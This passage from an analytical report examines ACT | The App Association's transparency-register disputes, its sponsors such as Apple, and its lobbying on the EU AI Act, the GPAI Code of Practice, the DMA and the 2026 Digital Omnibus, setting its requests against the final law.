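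The empty list of members was harder to defend. Readers could not use the entry to check whom the App Association spoke for, which was the point of the complaint. The association could argue that its five affiliations satisfied the rules, which ask for a registrant's "members and/or affiliation with relevant networks and associations". The European Commission quotes this wording in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies.

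No reply from the App Association or decision by the secretariat appears to be public. The group was still on the register in April 2024, with both fields empty, and in late 2025. It was therefore not permanently removed, but the secretariat may have investigated and cleared it, asked for corrections or rejected the complaint at the outset.

The Ombudsman's correspondence with the Commission about two other registrants, whom the published documents do not name, gives some idea of how the secretariat worked. In July 2022 someone complained that the two had concealed their links with each other. The secretariat suspended both registrations as a precaution and asked for explanations. It accepted these, along with some changes to the entries, and let both registrants stay. It closed one investigation after 11 days and the other after 27. In February 2024 the Ombudsman found maladministration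 in how the secretariat had carried out the investigations. She suggested that it seek more information from registrants and check doubtful claims against independent sources.

The European Commission replied that the secretariat already did both, and that it could consult the national bank's database and other official records for organisations with offices in Belgium. It agreed to clarify what registrants must declare as members and affiliates, and to revise that part of the registration form. The 488 names appeared in the App Association's entry some time after this exchange. The new guidance, the 2023 complaint or an ordinary update may have prompted the change.

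In the 2022 cases the secretariat sent its decisions to the complainant and the registrants. It may have done the same here without either side publishing the result.

### The workshops of March 2024

The dispute resumed when the Commission held public workshops on whether Apple, Amazon and other large platforms were complying with the DMA. Sax spoke for the App Association at the Apple and Amazon sessions. After the Apple session, he wrote on LinkedIn that the company was clearly committed to complying with the law. Five days later, the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's restrictions on developers.

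Silva and colleagues reported that Sax never mentioned when he spoke that Apple and Amazon fund the group. They also wrote that most participants with ties to the platforms had left those ties off their registration forms. This second claim was wrong because the Commission had released incomplete documents, which omitted affiliations that many participants had given. The authors added a correction.

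The criticism of what Sax left out when speaking still stands, because it does not depend on those forms. It is unclear whether the App Association declared its sponsors when it registered. heise online's article *Lobbycontrol*, published before the correction, reported that the group had taken part "without disclosing their corporate sponsors", which goes further than the corrected research supports.

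### Sponsors and members named since

In August 2026, ACT's "Who We Are" page listed Apple among six sponsors but did not state how much Apple pays. AT&T, which the site had listed in 2022, was no longer there. The page introduces the six with "like", so there may be others, possibly including Google. ip fray's *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception* (2025) reports that ACT named Google as a sponsor earlier that year and then stopped. ip fray, a site that covers patent disputes, presumed that Google was still paying because ACT had just filed a brief supporting it at the US Supreme Court. The brief is weak evidence of payment, and ACT's current page does not confirm any.

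The figure of 488 members comes from the same ip fray article, which compared it with the 5,000 that the App Association claims and concluded that the rest were imaginary or absent. ip fray is openly hostile to the group, calling it a "notorious astroturfing operation", and published the article a month before a vote on the group's application to join ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. The 488 include American and Australian companies, so they can't be just the European members. They could still be a fraction of the total, since the group says it names companies only with their consent. Other names appear occasionally, as in ACT's press release *Tech Founders and Startups Across Europe Gathered in Brussels*, which lists 19 member companies from ten EU countries.

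A second figure from the article is less reliable. The site gave the 488 names to two chatbots, Perplexity and ChatGPT, and reported that only 95 of the companies had their own apps in Apple's or Google's store. The list it printed as proof contains 85 names. ChatGPT's output also included the caveats that some of the other companies build apps for clients or distribute them privately, and that it could have missed niche or regional ones. A small technology company that writes software for hospitals, for example, has an interest in the AI Act even if it sells nothing in an app store.

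The article's objection about power, which does not rely on chatbots, is that the companies on the list are not members in the usual sense, because they pay nothing and do not elect the association's leaders. On its website, ACT offers them letter-writing campaigns, petitions and meetings with policymakers, but mentions no vote on its leaders or positions.

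## What the association has asked for since the Act became law, 2024 to 2026

For about ten months after the AI Act entered into force, the App Association mostly asked the EU to explain the law rather than change it. In June 2025 it called for a revision, and in October for a pause. The Digital Omnibus on AI then gave it part of what it wanted, mainly more time.

### The definition of AI and the banned practices

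In late 2024 the Commission asked for concrete examples while preparing guidelines on what counts as an AI system and on the practices the Act bans. In its response of 10 December, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), ACT gave all seven elements of the legal definition the top score for needing clarification. It wrote that the Act's scope "omits little to no software", and it wanted to replace words such as "may", "infers" and "can" with terms such as "is intended to".

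This overstated the problem. The Act's preamble already excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which should cover most of the functions the association wanted the guidelines to exclude, such as memory management and file systems. Guidelines also can't replace the wording of a law. The association had a better case on borderline statistical methods such as logistic regression, a simple way to estimate probabilities. The Commission acknowledged doubts about these methods in its questionnaire.

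The association repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to questions about the bans, saying that the text, read literally, would cover a wide range of software, some of it almost riskless. It said this even of systems that predict crimes or infer someone's religion from biometric data. But a ban applies only when a system meets several conditions at once, and the association named no product that met them by accident. More specifically, it worried that a loose definition of "subliminal techniques" could cover legitimate marketing, and it said that small firms need freedom to personalise their services.

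It also asked the EU to limit the Act to risks that a company actually knows about and can address. Excluding risks that a company can't address matches the association's long-standing view of shared responsibility. But excluding risks it doesn't know about would reward a company for not testing its product, since it can't know about faults it hasn't looked for.

### Qualified support in early 2025

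At the start of 2025, 19 member companies signed an ACT letter urging policymakers to implement the Act in a way that supports SMEs. The signatories also wanted the Code of Practice to stay optional in practice as well as on paper. ACT's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated briefing from about the same time, says the group shares the Act's goals.

In the briefing, the App Association also welcomed the Commission's plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The association argued that the EU should make the AI Act work before adding more rules specific to AI. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company that neglects its duties, but it does not compensate a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic app. The directive would have helped such a patient obtain evidence from the developer. It would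 also have made small developers easier to sue, so the association's members had their own reason to oppose it.

### The comments on general-purpose AI

ACT (2025) sent its comments on GPAI to the AI Office on 22 May. The Commission had asked about guidelines for providers of GPAI models, but most of the reply deals with the third draft of the Code of Practice. Two policy lawyers signed it, giving the association's Washington address. Mike Sax and the Brussels staff signed the later AI papers that year.

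Many of the objections concern the draft's safety and security section, which covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which costs many millions of euros.

One measure in that section required providers to evaluate their models to a standard comparable to that of leading scientific journals or machine-learning conferences. An SME without the money or expertise could do less, but only if it notified the AI Office and negotiated an alternative. ACT objected that small firms lack the lawyers for this, that the draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative, and that case-by-case decisions could be unpredictable. In a blog post that spring, it asked instead for guidance tiered by company size, ready-made templates and predictable timelines for the AI Office.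 The criticism is sound, because a firm can't budget for testing without knowing what the regulator will accept, although very few small firms would need this exemption.

Many more of them adapt an existing model. The draft limited their duties to "the extent of" their modifications, and the association pointed out that there is no standard way to separate a modification from the model's underlying behaviour. If the ten-person firm trains its rented model further on patient records and the app then gives women worse advice than men, the firm may be unable to tell whether its records or the original training caused this. The Commission's final guidelines, published in July 2025, removed much of the worry. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, a threshold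 few app developers will come near.

The association asked who would judge a developer's claim that details of its training data were trade secrets, and how the developer could withhold them. It thought small businesses might struggle to state the exact number of data points or the length of training. It also wanted providers to share only strictly necessary information with downstream users. Most small app developers are downstream users, so this would have limited the information they receive about the models they build on.

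Under the draft, providers would also define tiers of risk in advance and forecast when their models would reach them. The association replied that risks lie on a spectrum, that experts do not agree on fixed tiers, and that the EU should drop the forecasts because they are speculative. But a developer needs some estimate, even one that may prove wrong, to have safeguards ready before a model becomes dangerous. Tiers set in advance also let outsiders check whether a company kept to them, and they are harder to loosen than flexible criteria when a launch is near.

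The association wanted outside assessments to be compulsory only where a provider's own expertise was insufficient, and voluntary once a model was on the market. This would have favoured the largest developers, which have the most in-house expertise, while small providers would have been more likely to need to pay for an outside assessor. The main reason for outside assessment is that a company has an interest in the result of its own tests, and the rule would not have addressed that.

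In its comments, the association considered much of the draft's list of systemic risks speculative. It called "loss of control" particularly vague and wanted more prominence for privacy violations, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

### Would duties on large developers hurt small ones?

The App Association argued that heavier obligations on large developers could harm the SMEs that build on their products. This can happen because a provider with few competitors can raise its prices, and any provider can forbid certain uses by contract or delay a product in Europe. The risk is greatest when a duty adds a cost to every use of the model, or when the SME can't easily switch to another provider.

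But much of the cost of documentation is fixed, and a large provider can spread it across many customers. In an example invented to show the scale, a duty costs a provider €10 million a year, and the provider sells €2 billion worth of access to its models. Passing on the whole cost would raise prices by 0.5 per cent, so a small firm that spends €20,000 a year on access would pay €100 more. Doing its own testing of the model would cost the firm far more than that.

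So whether the firm gains depends on the duty and the app. Requiring the supplier to disclose a model's error rates and limits saves the developer of a diagnostic app some paperwork, but the developer of a sleep-advice app has almost none to save. Neither developer gets much direct help from tests of whether a model could assist in a cyberattack, though both could end up paying a little towards them.

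The association added, correctly, that a company's size is not necessarily a risk factor. The Act already ties its heaviest GPAI duties to a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size. Those duties fall mostly on large companies because large companies train most of the models they cover.

### Could small firms become providers themselves?

The association also says in its comments that SMEs "cannot assume" that they will not soon be GPAI providers. It cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model competed with those of much larger companies in early 2025. DeepSeek is a weak example because a hedge fund financed it, and the association names none of its own members in the comments as training such a model.

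The claim is plausible for the basic duties. The July 2025 guidelines generally treat a model that can generate text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A well-funded startup can afford that much training. The claim is much less convincing for the safety duties, which the association discussed for several pages.

The association's comments are also inconsistent about size. The association praises the draft for tailoring its expectations to smaller providers and complains that it does not do so enough, yet in the part on copyright it says it is "unclear why obligations should differ based on provider size". These positions can be partly reconciled, because a small company might reasonably fill in a shorter form but has no better right than a large one to copy someone else's software. However, the quoted objection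 is about obligations in general. The association also opposed heavier burdens on large developers. The simplest way to give small firms lighter duties without giving large ones heavier duties is to reduce the duties for everyone, including sponsors such as Amazon and Apple.

### The call for revision

By June 2025 the Commission had mentioned a possible simplification of the AI Act. ACT's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a response dated 4 June to the Commission's plans for spreading the use of AI, took up the idea and called for "meaningful revision and simplification", though it still described the Act as valuable.

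The association asked for clearer definitions of high-risk and general-purpose AI systems, practical toolkits for particular sectors, and a common EU framework for regulatory sandboxes. It also wanted "exemptions" for SMEs, but its examples were later deadlines, simpler conformity assessments and less documentation, which would still have left a small firm selling a high-risk system with duties.

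In August, ACT's *Burden reduction and simplification for competitiveness of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) asked for one definition across EU law of "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME limits. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

### AI under the Digital Markets Act

On 24 September 2025 the App Association opposed making AI a "core platform service" under the DMA, a category that includes app stores and search engines. ACT's *Consultation on AI in the Context of DMA Review* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a gateway to customers, and that the market is highly competitive. The association feared that new obligations would raise the price of AI tools that small firms use for tasks such as translation and customer support. It noted that the DMA already covers AI functions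 inside designated services.

In its response, the association also blames enforcement of the DMA for delays to AI features in Europe. Its evidence is a footnote linking to a June 2024 Reuters report that Apple would delay such features and blamed EU rules. The text itself never names Apple or mentions that Apple funds the association.

In its response, the association accepted Apple's explanation for its decision and, like Apple, wanted less intervention. This does not show that Apple requested or wrote the response. Developers who wanted to use the delayed features had their own reason to complain, and other large AI companies would also have benefited from the association's position. Cases where members and Apple want different things would be more telling. For example, a small firm with its own voice assistant might want the DMA to give it the same access to the iPhone that Apple's assistant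 has, but the association did not ask for this in its response.

ACT's *Global App Economy Conference 2026* (2026), a later booklet of policy priorities, weakens the argument that AI is not a gateway. According to the booklet, SMEs "rely on platform-provided AI tools" to compete internationally, while large firms can develop their own. If so, the platforms that supply the tools have some of the power that the DMA is meant to limit.

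### The pause and the Digital Omnibus

ACT made its strongest request on 14 October 2025, in its *Consultation on the Digital Omnibus*. It urged the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's obligations until the rules were "clear and stabilised", and cited a proposal by the AI Champions Initiative, a business group, for a two-year "stop-the-clock". Its main reason was that many obligations would start in 2026 while the standards and guidelines explaining how to meet them were unfinished.

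Civil society groups had already rejected the idea. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports a letter of 9 July 2025 in which 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the civil liberties group Liberties' reply to the same consultation, said the Commission should dismiss such calls "out of hand". But other business groups shared the App Association's concern. After the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November, the small-business federation SMEunited welcomed the delay of some provisions until standards were ready, EUbusiness reported. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* also welcomed the longer deadlines. The App Association's request for more time is therefore little evidence of Apple's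 influence.

ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), published in February, supported the Commission's plan to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. During the trilogues, ACT's *Ensuring the adoption of the AI and Digital Omnibus deliver real simplification* (2026), a letter of 5 May, sided with the Parliament on AI in regulated products and with the Council on marking AI-generated content. It also backed the new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

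The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table compares the group's requests with the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Subject | What the group asked for | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | A pause; cited a proposal for two years | 16 months' delay for listed uses, 12 for AI in regulated products |
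| Link to standards | No high-risk duties before standards and guidance exist | Fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Marking AI-generated content | Grace period until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 December 2026, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products | Move the AI duties into the law for each sector | Done for machinery; the Commission may limit overlapping duties for other products |
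| Small mid-caps | The same relief as SMEs | Simpler documentation, proportionate quality management, sandbox priority and lower caps on fines |
| Training staff to understand AI | Guidance in place of a vague duty | A softer duty, with no guaranteed level of knowledge |
| GPAI duties | Less burden on SMEs | No change to the main duties |

In August 2026, ACT published its own assessment of the outcome in *What European startups and SMEs should know*. It counted the new dates and the relief for small mid-caps as successes, but conceded that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper. It did not mention that the law had dropped the link to standards or that the grace period for marking was two months shorter than it had requested.

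The relief for small mid-caps does not affect the ten-person firm with a diagnostic app. A simpler way to set up a quality management system is more useful to it. The original Act offered this only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, and the Omnibus extends it to all SMEs. The new EU-level sandbox, which the tally also lists as a gain, will probably not help the firm. It is for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also makes the underlying model and those built into very large platforms. A firm that uses another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

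The firm may gain most from a change to Article 25. A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. The Omnibus expressly names AI models in this rule and lets authorities fine those who break it. The group did not ask for this change in any of its three papers on the Omnibus or mention it in its tally.

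The association does complain in the tally that members who build "on or with foundation models" got no relief from the GPAI rules. But that relief would have gone to the companies that make the models, and most small developers would have benefited only if their suppliers passed on the savings.
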